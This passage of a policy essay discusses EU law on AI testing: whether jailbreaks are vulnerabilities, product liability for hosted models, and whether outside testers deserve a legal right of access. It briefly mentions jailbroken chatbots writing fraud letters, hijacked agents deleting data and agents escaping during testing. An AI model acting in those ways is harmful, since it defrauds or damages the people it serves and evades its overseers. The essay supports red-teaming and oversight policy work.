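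It is also unclear whether a jailbreak counts as a vulnerability under the Act. The Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit, which fits a hijacked agent better than a chatbot that writes an insulting poem.

The new Product Liability Directive applies more directly to hosted models. It treats software as a product even when customers only use it over a network, and it covers products that enter the market after 9 December 2026. Products already on the market by then stay under the old rules, though a large enough later change may turn one into a new product. The directive makes manufacturers liable for harm from a defect even if they were careful, but it doesn't require anyone to search for vulnerabilities.

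The directive covers injury, damage to property and the loss of private data, but not purely financial loss. A family may therefore have a claim if a hijacked agent deletes its photographs, but a pensioner would have to rely on national law if a jailbroken chatbot wrote the letter that tricked her out of her savings. This leaves developers with a weak incentive to search for vulnerabilities that allow this kind of fraud, where they already bear little of the cost.

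For the harms it does cover, the directive gives a developer less reason to stay ignorant of defects. A court can order the company to disclose evidence once the victim has presented a plausible case, and can presume a defect if the company refuses. The company can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, but not merely because its own staff hadn't looked. Published work by outside testers is part of that knowledge, so a developer that ignores it weakens its defence.

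### Should outsiders have a right of access?

European law requires developers to search for vulnerabilities, while New York's law mainly requires them to explain what they do. Even under the Code, outside testing depends heavily on developers' choices, because they select the evaluators and can use the exceptions. Only the Commission has a clear right to deep access against a developer's wishes. None of these rules seems to protect a good-faith tester who works without an invitation. The Cyber Resilience Act will require companies to receive her report about a covered product, but it doesn't require them to promise that they won't sue her or close her account.

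One argument for a binding right of access is that developers can easily withdraw voluntary access, as the UK AI Security Institute found with Claude Mythos 5.1. Brundage and colleagues add that developers usually grant access through private contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and can influence when a test takes place, what it covers and what is published. Competition also discourages openness, because a developer that admits outside testers risks delay and embarrassment that a more secretive rival avoids. If every leading developer had to admit them, none would lose an advantage to the others by doing so.

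One argument against such a right of access is that more outside testing creates more chances for weights to leak or agents to escape. A government may also use its access for other purposes, and the Fable 5 suspension showed how quickly a disagreement over a jailbreak can become tied to a government's other disputes. Bloomberg notes that EU investigations could increase tensions with the United States, whose president accuses the EU of targeting American companies.

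There may also be too few testers to make good use of the right. Suppose 300 models a year passed the EU's threshold and each needed six outside specialists for three weeks. That would take 5,400 weeks of work, or a year of full-time work for more than 110 people. A shortage of testers would encourage superficial tests. Restricting the duty to the five to 15 companies that the Code's drafters had in mind would make it far more practical.

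These objections are strongest against a general right to weights and training data. They support giving that right to a public body with secure facilities and a duty of confidentiality, as the EU has done on paper, and limiting it to the most capable models. They are much weaker against protecting people who test what any customer can already use, because these testers don't see the weights or need to work in the developer's offices. Brundage and colleagues call for targeted safe harbours that apply only to people who follow established good practice and that still leave victims someone to hold liable. A legislature could add a duty to acknowledge reports and a limit on how long a developer can delay publication, like the 30-business-day limit the Code already sets for selected evaluators.
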